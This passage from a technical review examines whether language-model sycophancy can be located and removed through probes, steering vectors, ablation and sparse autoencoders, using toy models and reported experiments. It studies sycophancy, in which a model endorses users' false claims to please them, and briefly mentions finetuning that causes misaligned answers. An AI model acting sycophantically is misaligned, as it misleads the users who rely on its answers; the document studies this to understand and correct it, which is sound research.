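| System prompt | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

In Gemma, steering along the residual-stream direction that separated sycophantic answers from others with 99.6% accuracy barely changed how often the model was sycophantic. In Llama, steering the residual stream lowered the sycophancy rate by 7.5 points, but random directions in the attention heads and MLPs lowered it by 9 and 7 points respectively, so the drop may have little to do with sycophancy. Asking Llama to be truthful worked better than steering its residual stream or its MLPs. Steering a few attention heads was the only method that beat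 all the baselines in both models.

When Genadi and colleagues steered four of Llama's MLP layers at once, the accuracy of its first answers fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several layers also often produced gibberish such as "Einstein, but Einstein...". The head directions transferred unevenly to other question sets. Steering the heads reduced Gemma's sycophancy rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, which contains school science questions.

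They also tried a more flexible non-linear probe. It found a strong signal in more attention heads than the linear probe did, but the direction taken from it was less effective at steering Gemma. They suspect that some of the extra heads only correlate with sycophancy, and note that high probe accuracy needs a steering experiment to back it up.

### When separation does predict steering

It would be wrong to conclude that separation has nothing to do with steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured both across six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, they computed a difference-in-means direction *μ* from half of the examples, along with a signal-to-noise ratio:

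SNR = ‖*μ*‖² / (total variance in one group + total variance in the other)

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, so the ratio is high when the groups are far apart relative to the spread within them. On the other half of the examples, they added *λμ* to the activations for a range of multipliers *λ* and measured how quickly the model's preference shifted towards the target answer as *λ* increased. They call this rate steerability.

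The two quantities were strongly correlated (*r* = 0.76 overall, and 0.69 to 0.82 within each model). The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling separately for differences between datasets and between layers. In artificial data with a known true direction, estimates of that direction were more accurate when the ratio was high. This suggests that the two quantities are correlated because steering works better when the added direction is closer to the one the model represents.

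Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat across 36 datasets. Where the two groups were well separated along the difference-in-means direction, steering had larger effects and had the opposite of the intended effect on fewer examples. It did so on roughly a third of examples overall, and on 3% to 50% of examples in individual datasets.

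Braun also fitted classifiers that could choose a better direction, and one separated the groups completely even in a dataset where steering worked badly. This is unremarkable under the counting argument, because there were 1,000 examples and the model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. A boundary was almost guaranteed to exist, so the informative quantity was the size of the gap between the groups relative to their spread.

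Separation and steerability may be linked partly because both depend on the length of *μ*. Doubling that length doubles how far each unit of *λ* pushes the activations, and a longer *μ* also raises the signal-to-noise ratio. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the ratio's numerator and denominator separately on the personality datasets, and the full ratio predicted steerability better in every model except one. They also found that a measure of whether individual pairs of examples point the same way as *μ* did nearly as well, though its formula ignores the length of *μ*. This doesn't fully rule out an effect of length, because Braun found that pairs pointing in conflicting directions partly cancel out, which shortens their average.

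Both studies describe their results as correlations. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that a third factor could make a behaviour both easy to separate and easy to steer, and Braun suggests that this factor might be a coherent linear representation of the behaviour in the model. Neither study tested whether making the groups more separable would improve steering. Both also used multiple-choice answers, which leave out most of what a chat model does when a user objects.

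These findings are compatible with the weak residual-stream steering in Gemma. Bhattarai and Alhanai, like Braun, mostly compared different behaviours and measured the degree of separation along the direction they added. Genadi and colleagues compared different parts of the network for a single behaviour, and their probe accuracies were so close to 100% that they could barely distinguish good places to steer from bad ones. So the degree of separation, measured with proper controls, is a reasonable way to choose which directions to test, but it can't replace testing them.

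### Information that is present but not used

If a linear probe performs well on held-out examples and outperforms one trained on shuffled labels, the activations it reads contain information about sycophancy that a linear function can extract. Such a probe could help to flag sycophantic replies even if the model never uses the direction it finds. The probe's accuracy does not show whether later parts of the network use this information.

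In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction before the current work on sycophancy. They studied which grammatical information BERT, an earlier language model from Google, relies on when it predicts words. To do this, they trained a linear classifier for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions that the classifier used. They repeated this on what was left until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common label. If BERT had been using the property, these deletions should worsen its word predictions more than deleting the same number of random directions would.

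A probe could identify broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92% accuracy. Deleting that information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, with an accuracy of 85% compared with 59% for guessing. But deleting this information didn't reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

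One possible explanation is that earlier layers had already used the phrase boundaries, and the information was still there. The result also depended somewhat on the task. When BERT predicted a hidden word, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its score by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with how much BERT relied on the property, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

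Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the original method of deleting information could destroy too much else. When they used it to delete information about how words depend on each other grammatically, word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%, but deleting the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%. Nobody could therefore tell from the drop whether the grammatical information had made any difference.

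They then deleted one direction per label, computed from differences between averages, much like the directions in the sycophancy experiments. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, while random deletions of the same size left it at 94.0%. BERT did use the information, though far less than the original method had suggested. They didn't have the data to retest phrase boundaries. However, deleting too much should make a property look more important than it is, so this criticism probably doesn't undermine the finding that BERT could do without phrase boundaries.

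The equivalent test for sycophancy is to delete the direction and check whether the model becomes less deferential. The result can be hard to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate for the deletion, and the deletion may push activations outside their natural range.

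## How can a mechanism spread across a network leave one clean direction?

Deleting a direction from a model's activations also affects anything else that depends on that direction. Such side effects are hard to rule out under superposition, when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is any property the network represents, such as a text being in French or a user sounding unsure. With more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one partly changes others.

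Even without superposition, a mechanism with many parts can use a single direction, since many attention heads can write along it and many later components can read from it. A probe would find one clean direction in either case.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compressed a list of feature values *x*ᵢ into fewer dimensions and then tried to recover them. It gave every feature a direction *W*ᵢ and stored the sum:

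*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

To recover a feature, the network measured *h* along that feature's direction, added an offset *b*ᵢ, and replaced any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

estimate of *x*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ)

A network with two dimensions for five features kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest when the features were usually active. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

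Features can overlap with little error when each is rarely active. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension as *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first and ReLU(−*h*) the second, except when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active 5% of the time, they cancel on 0.25% of inputs. A network that kept only the first feature and always output 0 for the second would be wrong about the second on 5% of inputs.

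Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Researchers first suspected superposition because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen without superposition. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating the features by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both, although the features are still at right angles. Training can also assign several features to one neuron by accident, even when there are neurons to spare.

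Other evidence is suggestive. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found three neurons whose sum identified one compound word almost perfectly, although neurons of this kind also responded to unrelated phrases. The researchers did not show that the model had more features than neurons. Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that a language model's error falls in proportion to 1/width if its features overlap heavily. They measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1, but they examined overlap only in the output layer, where they treated each token as a feature.

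So superposition is plausible in language models but not established. The difficulty for sycophancy can arise without full superposition, though, whenever the sycophancy direction overlaps with another feature's direction. This can happen even in a network with enough dimensions to keep them separate.

### Deleting one of three overlapping features

Consider a network with two dimensions and three features at 120 degrees to each other:

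*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *f*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Let *f*₁ mean that the model is about to defer, *f*₂ that the user is a beginner, and *f*₃ that the user is anxious. Each feature's direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two directions is −1/2. Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

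For a user who is a beginner and nothing else, the activation is *f*₂, and the three products are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the beginner feature, with its correct value of 1. The network can therefore store three features in two dimensions without error, as long as only one is active at a time.

Suppose an experimenter now deletes the deference direction by setting the first coordinate to zero. This turns *f*₂ into (0, √3/2) and *f*₃ into (0, −√3/2), which point in opposite directions. If the user is both a beginner and anxious, the activation starts as *f*₂ + *f*₃ = (−1, 0), and the deletion turns it into (0, 0). Later layers then receive the same activation as for a user who is neither. Deleting the deference direction has erased both features, even though the deference feature was never active for this user.

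Steering causes a different problem. Subtracting *f*₁ from an activation of (0, 0) gives (−1, 0), which raises the readings for "beginner" and "anxious" from 0 to 1/2. An anxious beginner would produce the same activation. If later layers respond to such users with simple words and reassurance, steering against sycophancy will produce that response for everyone.

For any unit direction *w* and feature direction *f*, the two interventions change the reading of *f* before ReLU as follows:

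- subtracting *λw* changes it by −*λ*(*w*·*f*)
- deleting *w* changes it by −(*h*·*w*)(*w*·*f*)

Steering shifts the reading by the same amount on every input, while the effect of deletion depends on the activation's original component along *w*.

These effects would be smaller in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions than in a plane, because two random directions there typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Subtracting one unit of a direction would shift an unrelated feature by about 0.016, and a small negative offset in the layer that reads the feature could filter that out. Subtracting ten units would shift it by about 0.16, which the offset is less likely to filter out.

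The overlaps may not be random either. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly attributed side effects to random superposition and have rarely looked for patterns in them. Prieto and colleagues (2026), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, found that features which often occur together can share similar directions, because each then helps the network recover the other. Deference may well occur alongside praise and reassurance in training text. The three directions could then overlap by far more than 1/64, and steering against deference would weaken the other two.

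Some evidence suggests that such overlaps matter in real models. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Minegishi and colleagues (2026), as reported by Shi and colleagues, proposed that this happens because the training also strengthens features whose directions overlap with the intended one. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the half of the training examples closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less, but filtering them with another language model worked about as well, so the result only modestly supports the explanation.

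A clean separation between sycophantic and other answers doesn't guarantee that the overlaps between features are small. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, the signal-to-noise ratio, their measure of separation, had no detectable relationship with the largest overlap (a correlation of −0.01).

Side effects from deleting a direction also don't prove that deference lacks a mechanism of its own. Suppose one attention head only writes *f*₁, and the model is deferring to a beginner. The activation is *f*₁ + *f*₂ = (1/2, √3/2). Silencing the head leaves *f*₂, with a beginner reading of 1, while deleting the direction leaves (0, √3/2), with a beginner reading of 3/4. The mechanism can therefore be removed, but deleting the direction is a poor way to do it. The two features are still slightly coupled, because the head's signal had been lowering the beginner reading to 1/2. In Simon's terms,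 whether they count as separate depends on how much of this interaction one is willing to ignore.

### One direction with forty writers

Now suppose there are no overlaps, but forty attention heads each write 1/40 of a deference signal along the same direction *w*. The total along *w* is 40 × 1/40 = 1 when the model is about to defer and 0 otherwise, so a boundary at 1/2 separates the two cases perfectly. The difference-in-means direction is *w*, and subtracting it cancels the signal.

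Silencing one head lowers the total by 2.5%, to 39/40, even if no other head compensates. An experimenter who tested the heads one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. With nineteen heads silenced, the total would be 21/40, still on the sycophantic side of the boundary.

The direction can separate the two groups much better than any single head that contributes to it. Suppose each head's output also has normally distributed noise, independent of the other heads, with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is twice the head's own signal. A single head would then separate the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.64. When all forty heads are summed, the signal grows to 1 but the noise only to 0.05 × √40, or about 0.32, and the AUROC rises to about 0.99.

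The forty heads could also be responding to different things. Some might copy the user's stated answer, while others respond to a claim of expertise or to signs of annoyance. Because their outputs are added together, the component along *w* doesn't show which heads produced it, so probing or steering along *w* can't distinguish forty heads from one.

Finding *w* with a probe also doesn't show how later components use it, because the activations in which the probe found *w* could be identical in two networks that use it differently. If a single component reads *w* and uses it only to control whether the model agrees, deleting *w* changes only agreement. Deleting it also changes the tone, length and caveats if forty components read it and use it to set those as well.

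It is hard to tell from the weights which components read *w*. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition creates misleading connections between features. They consider these a central obstacle to explaining how a network works in general rather than on a single example. Shi and colleagues explain that the measured connection between two features also includes a contribution from every other feature that overlaps with them. A component can therefore appear to read *w* when it reads a neighbouring direction. Olah and colleagues studied this in toy models and describe their confidence as low.

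### Which kinds of spread conflict with modularity?

"Distributed" can describe any of these arrangements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024), a report on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, classifies superposition as a type of distributed representation. Whether a distributed mechanism can still be a module depends on what it is spread over.

A mechanism can be spread over many neurons and still be modular. In the 45-degree rotation example, both neurons respond to both features, yet anyone who knows the two directions can change one feature without changing the other. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special status.

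A mechanism spread across many components, such as the forty heads, can still be modular as long as the weights that produce the deference signal don't also produce something another behaviour needs.

A mechanism can also be spread over layers. A layer's output stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it, so many layers can contribute to one signal. Lindsey and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues discuss, found features that were present across most of a network's layers, some of which changed direction between layers. A mechanism spread this way is harder to remove, because deleting *w* at layer 15 doesn't remove what layer 20 adds. But all of these contributions could still contribute only to deference.

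The most serious conflict arises when deference depends on several features that have other uses. It might depend on what the user believes, whether that belief is false, and how confident the user sounds. A difference in means would combine these features into one vector. If they also affect the model's explanations and tone, removing them would change those too. A narrower removal might still be possible if a single later step combines the features to produce deference and nothing else uses the result.

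### Can sycophancy be varied independently?

Much of the case for steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions and that moving along a direction changes the concept in the output. A stronger version adds that concepts that can change independently have directions at right angles, given a suitable way of measuring angles. If this were true of deference, steering against it would leave all independent concepts unchanged.

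*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the stronger version can't hold in general. Its example uses three concepts, each of which corresponds to flipping the sign of one coordinate in three-dimensional space. Each can change without the others. But when a network has to represent them in two dimensions, no way of measuring angles puts all three at right angles to each other, so changing one will affect another.

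They propose dropping the requirement of right angles while keeping the idea that each concept has a fixed direction. The difference between two activations is then a weighted sum of concept directions *a*ᵢ that may overlap:

*v* = *α*₁*a*₁ + *α*₂*a*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*a*ₙ

Different combinations can produce the same *v*. In the 120-degree example, −*f*₁ equals *f*₂ + *f*₃, so a change of (−1, 0) could mean that the model stopped deferring or that it started treating the user as an anxious beginner. Gao and colleagues argue that this ambiguity explains why a steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another, and report consistent evidence from 100 concepts and several models.

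The counterexample applies only when there are more independent concepts than dimensions, and it doesn't show that the overlaps are large. A defender of steering could reasonably reply that most overlaps might be too small to matter in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The bigger problem for sycophancy is that Gao and colleagues still define a concept as a pair of attributes of a text, such as male and female, that can change independently. It isn't clear that sycophantic agreement fits this definition, because it requires a user to state a false claim and the model to endorse it. Turning sycophantic agreement into genuine agreement means changing whether the claim is true, so a direction computed from that contrast, such as Pandey's, may represent the truth of the claim rather than a tendency to please.

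A network might control two attributes with one mechanism even when they can vary independently in text. A writer can agree or disagree with someone, with or without discussing their view. But in the shared system described earlier, a single user signal *m* controlled both agreement and discussion of the user's view. Treating concepts as independent inside the network because they are independent in language would assume the modularity that the experiments are supposed to test.

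### Would a better set of directions help?

A defender of the removable layer could say that these problems come from using crude directions. A difference in means mixes together everything that differs between two groups of examples, while a finer method might find a separate feature for sycophancy. The usual candidate is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation with a few of them:

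*z* = ReLU(*Uh* + *b*), approximation of *h* = *Dz* + *c*

The columns of *D* are the directions, and the entries of *z*, called latents, give the amount of each. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping most latents at zero.

An accurate dictionary would help in the 120-degree example. When only the beginner feature is active, the latent for *f*₁ is zero, so deleting that latent's contribution changes nothing, whereas deleting the direction *f*₁ would weaken the beginner feature.

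Marks and colleagues (2025) showed this advantage in an experiment that Shi and colleagues describe. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the latents the classifier relied on and deleted those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a 70-million-parameter model and from 18.2% to 50.0% with Gemma-2-2B. Deleting the same number of random latents made almost no difference.

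SAEs have also produced a latent labelled "sycophancy", one of millions that *Scaling Monosemanticity* extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues report that changing selected latents altered the model's output in line with their labels, but caution that the paper published chosen successes and tuned the strength of the changes by hand.

Recovering such a latent would suggest that the model's activations contain a fairly specific signal related to sycophancy, but the latent could still miss much of the behaviour. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate latent for that word activated instead. Training favours this because it penalises activating two latents more than activating one. Similarly, a sycophancy latent could stay at zero whenever the user claims to be a doctor, and deleting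 it would then leave deference to doctors in place.

An SAE can also split one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues (2025) created artificial data with only two features and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary with two latents. Finding several sycophancy latents therefore wouldn't show that there are several mechanisms. A good score on the standard tests also doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's own features, because Korznikov and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the same scores on several of them with directions that had barely moved from their random starting points.

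So far, SAEs have no clear advantage over simpler directions for steering. Wu and colleagues (2025) scored steered answers from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed a concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. SAE latents averaged 0.165 and difference-in-means directions 0.239, while prompting the model to express the concept scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got much better results from SAEs by using labelled examples to choose the latents, so poor selection explains part of the gap.

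Suppose none of these problems arises, and an SAE perfectly recovers the user signal *m* from the shared system. A researcher could easily label this signal "sycophancy", since it is active in every sycophantic answer. It would be a real feature of the network, but deleting it would still change how the model discusses the user's view.

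## Why can adding a direction and removing it give opposite verdicts?

Researchers usually interpret adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient, meaning that adding it is enough to produce a behaviour. They interpret ablating it as evidence on whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour can't occur without it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses this interpretation. A direction that carried the whole mechanism of sycophancy should pass both tests, but some directions pass only one.

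### Three ways to change one number

Let *d* be a direction of length 1. The dot product *h*·*d* is then a single number, the component of the activation *h* along *d*. Three interventions change it:

- addition: *h*′ = *h* + *αd*
- ablation: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*
- replacement: *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d* + *zd*

When adding a direction, the experimenter chooses *α*, which is negative when the aim is to weaken a behaviour. Replacement sets the component along *d* to a value *z* that the model produced on another input. All three operations leave the part of the activation at right angles to *d* unchanged.

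Suppose the component averages 5 when the model answers neutrally and 6 when it answers sycophantically. The interventions then have these results:

| Intervention | Neutral input (starts at 5) | Sycophantic input (starts at 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with *α* = −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement with *z* = 5 | 5 | 5 |

Addition shifts every input equally, so it brings the sycophantic input to the neutral value but pushes the neutral input below it. Ablation shifts the inputs by 5 and 6, although they differ by only 1. Replacement moves the sycophantic input to the neutral value and leaves the neutral input unchanged.

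Ablation sets a direction's component to zero, which removes the behaviour only if zero means the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that this is often not the case, because typical activations can be far from zero and models usually show some of the behaviour by default. They instead set the component to its average on examples without the behaviour, then add as much of the direction as they want. In one recurrent model, ablation produced gibberish, while their method produced coherent text.

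Ablation sets the component to zero, which can also lie on the sycophantic side of its usual values. If the component averaged −6 on neutral inputs and −5 on sycophantic ones, ablation would push it past the sycophantic value on every input and might make the model more deferential. A similar problem might have contributed to Pandey's result in Gemma-2-27B, where ablation made the model more sycophantic. The component along Pandey's direction was higher when the user was wrong than when the user was right. If it was positive in both cases, ablation would have moved it past its usual value for users who were right.

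### Three mechanisms that split the verdicts

Adding a direction and removing it can give conflicting results even when zero is the neutral value. Suppose *a* and *b* are signals that are each 0 or 1, and the component along *d* equals *a*.

In the first mechanism, the model defers if the user states an opinion (*a* = 1) or claims to be an expert (*b* = 1). In the sycophantic examples, users do both. Adding *d* to a neutral input sets *a* to 1, and the model defers. Ablating *d* on a sycophantic input sets *a* to 0, but *b* is still 1, so the model defers. Addition therefore changes the model's behavior and ablation doesn't, even though *a* is part of the mechanism.

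In the second case, the model defers only if the user states an opinion (*a* = 1) and the model is unsure of its answer (*b* = 1). Ablating *d* now ends the deference. But adding *d* to a neutral input has no effect if the model is sure of its answer, because *b* is still 0. Adding *d* would make the model defer on questions that left it unsure, so the verdict also depends on the choice of questions.

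Subtracting *d* from a sycophantic input would have the same effect as ablating *d* in both mechanisms, because both operations turn *a* from 1 to 0. So the important difference is between switching the signal on and switching it off. Many sycophancy experiments steer by subtraction, and their results can't be assumed to hold when *d* is added.

A third mechanism shows how a large push can succeed for the wrong reason. As before, *t* is 1 or −1 depending on whether the model represents the claim as true or false, and the model endorses the claim when *y* is above zero. Let *z* now be the component along *d*, and suppose that

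*y* = *t* + 2*b* − *D*, where *D* = ReLU(−*z* − 8)

The signal *b* produces the deference. On ordinary inputs *z* always equals *b*, so a probe on *z* separates sycophantic from neutral inputs perfectly, but *z* has no effect on the answer. *D* is a general disagreement pathway that becomes active only when *z* falls below −8, so it is always zero on ordinary inputs, where *z* is 0 or 1.

When a user states a false claim, *b* and *z* are both 1 and *y* = −1 + 2 = 1, so the model endorses it. Ablating *d* sets *z* to 0 but leaves *y* at 1. Subtracting 14 sets *z* to −13, which makes *D* equal to 5 and *y* equal to −4, so the model rejects the claim. An experimenter who tested only false claims would report that steering had removed the sycophancy. But for a true claim, the same subtraction gives *y* = 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so the model rejects true claims too.

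Adding a direction can therefore change the behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. One warning sign is that the addition pushes the component outside the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs.

### How hard does steering push?

Some effective steering vectors are far larger than the changes that occur naturally. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this on two word tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a new word. They then shuffled the answers to the examples and tried to restore the right behaviour by adding a steering vector at one layer.

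They compared the results with a strong reference intervention, which replaced the final token's activation at that layer and every later one with the activation from the correct prompt. Each figure below is the gain in the model's preference for the right answer, as a percentage of the gain from the reference intervention.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
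| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The full-strength steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked, but it didn't recreate the activation that the correct prompt would have produced at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering was effective there, so their results don't show how common such large vectors are.

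Another edit in the same study passed a much stricter test. The researchers trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down each state as it went. They changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they kept the edit and changed the move, the next state changed to match. This is good evidence that the model was computing with the edited value, because the edit's effect depended on the next move.

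Steering studies often compare a direction with random ones. This is a worthwhile test of whether the effects are specific to that direction, but as Raj (2026) notes in *How Far Can You Steer?*, specific effects do not make a direction the unique mechanism of a behaviour. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along learned directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy. Steering shifted the probability of the intended answer by an average of about 12 percentage points across the seven behaviours. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did directions computed from shuffled labels or random directions that disturbed unrelated text as much as the learned ones did. The third toy mechanism could pass all of these controls, because a random push would barely change *z* and so would not reach the disagreement pathway.

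### Testing a direction at its natural values

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) sets out four claims that people often conflate when they interpret a feature.

- **Association**: the feature separates inputs with a behaviour from inputs without it.
- **Control**: changing the feature changes the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency**: the feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
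- **Use**: the model's own computation depends on the feature.

Probes test association and ordinary steering tests control. To test the other two claims, sufficiency and use, Che and Li replace a feature's value with the value it had on another input. Installation measures sufficiency by copying the value from an input where the model shows the behaviour into a matched input where it doesn't. Removal measures use by copying a value the other way. Both scores are fractions of the natural difference in behaviour between the two kinds of input, so an installation score of 1 means the copied value reproduces the whole difference.

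A third test, downstream rescue, also measures whether the model uses the feature. The experimenter weakens the behaviour with an edit early in the network, then restores the feature to its natural value at a later layer while leaving the edit in place. If the behaviour returns, the edit must have acted at least partly through the feature.

Their main experiments concern entity knowledge, not sycophancy. A model may answer a question about a famous film but respond "I don't know" to one about an obscure film. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) had found two sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B related to this behaviour, one more active for familiar entities and the other for unfamiliar ones.

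The results supported both association and control. The two latents separated known from unknown entities with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745. When steered with the unknown-entity latent, the model declined to answer 79% of questions, up from 33%.

That steering took the latent far outside its natural range. On 400 other questions, its median value was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7, but steering pushed it to about 118. When Che and Li set it to 15.5, a high but natural value, the model declined 38.5% of questions, compared with 37% without an edit. Setting it to about 118 raised the rate to 49%. This was lower than with the original steering, probably because they edited only one token this time.

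The known-entity latent failed a similar test. The model was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, so that activation contained the relevant information. Copying only the latent's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

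These failures could just mean that the sparse autoencoder had found poor features, so Che and Li also computed difference-in-means directions between known and unknown entities in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity and edited the activation at the entity's last token. The table shows how many questions each model declined to answer.

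| Condition | Llama (400 pairs) | Gemma (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, no edit | 120 | 45 |
| Known entity, unknown-entity value installed | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown entity, no edit | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown entity, known-entity value copied in (removal) | 287 | 61 |
| Unknown entity, early edit only | 249 | 64 |
| Unknown entity, early edit and direction restored | 262 | 66 |

In Llama, the natural difference was 299 − 120 = 179 questions. Installation added 160 refusals to answer, or 89% of that difference, while removal took away 12, or 7%. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect. The natural difference was 41 questions; installation reproduced 11 (27%) and removal eliminated 25 (61%). Rescue was weak in both models, reversing 26% of the early edit's effect in Llama and 9% in Gemma.

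An experimenter who only added the direction would have called it the main cause of the behaviour in Llama and a minor one in Gemma, while only removing it would have suggested the reverse. The number of pairs was modest, especially for Gemma, but the 95% intervals for adding and removing don't overlap in either model (84–95% for adding and 2–12% for removing in Llama, 12–42% and 46–77% in Gemma).

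Gemma's results suggest a mechanism that needs several signals at once. Removing one signal disrupts the behaviour, while installing or restoring one achieves little because the others are missing. In Llama, installing a signal has a strong effect and removing one has a weak effect, which suggests that any one of several signals is enough. But in that case, restoring one signal in the rescue test should have brought back most of the behaviour, and it didn't. The early edit may have acted mainly through other routes, and an edit to one token misses whatever the model has stored at other tokens.

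The effect of removing a direction can depend heavily on where it is removed. For a direction for refusing instructions, setting its component at one layer and one token to the value typical of refusals raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Setting it there to the value typical of answers lowered them by only 6 points, but ablating the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The two local interventions alone would have made the direction seem sufficient but largely unnecessary for refusal.

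Che and Li also report a feature set that did well on all three tests. Pythia-70M, a very small model, had to choose "is" or "are" to match a singular or plural subject. For a set of 147 latents related to this choice, installation reproduced 95% of the natural difference, removal eliminated 95% of it, and rescue reversed 88% of the early edit's effect. So features can pass these tests, though the grammar task is much simpler than deciding whether to contradict someone.

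Even here, the result depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. A second method matched the requested latent values far more exactly but did worse on installation (80%) and rescue (56%). Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the latents, and the two methods changed it differently.

For sycophancy, a comparable test would take a conversation in which the user states a wrong answer and a matched one in which the user states no answer, and copy the component from each into the other. Wang and colleagues swapped late activations between such runs, but they swapped whole activations rather than a single direction.

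### When later parts of the network compensate

Removal can also look weak because other layers compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on unrelated prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer than usual.

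When a layer in the middle of the network was ablated, changes of this kind in later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost, across 1,209 prompts. Part of the recovery came from MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's score and did so less after the ablation.

The backup signal in the first toy mechanism is active all along, whereas these layers change their output only after the ablation. The behaviour survives in both cases, but an experimenter can tell them apart by repeating the ablation with every later component frozen at its original output. If the ablation then has a much larger effect, the later components were compensating for it.

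In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect when they ablated individual attention heads, across several families of models and on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have repaired the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. On average it was incomplete, so ablation still had some effect.

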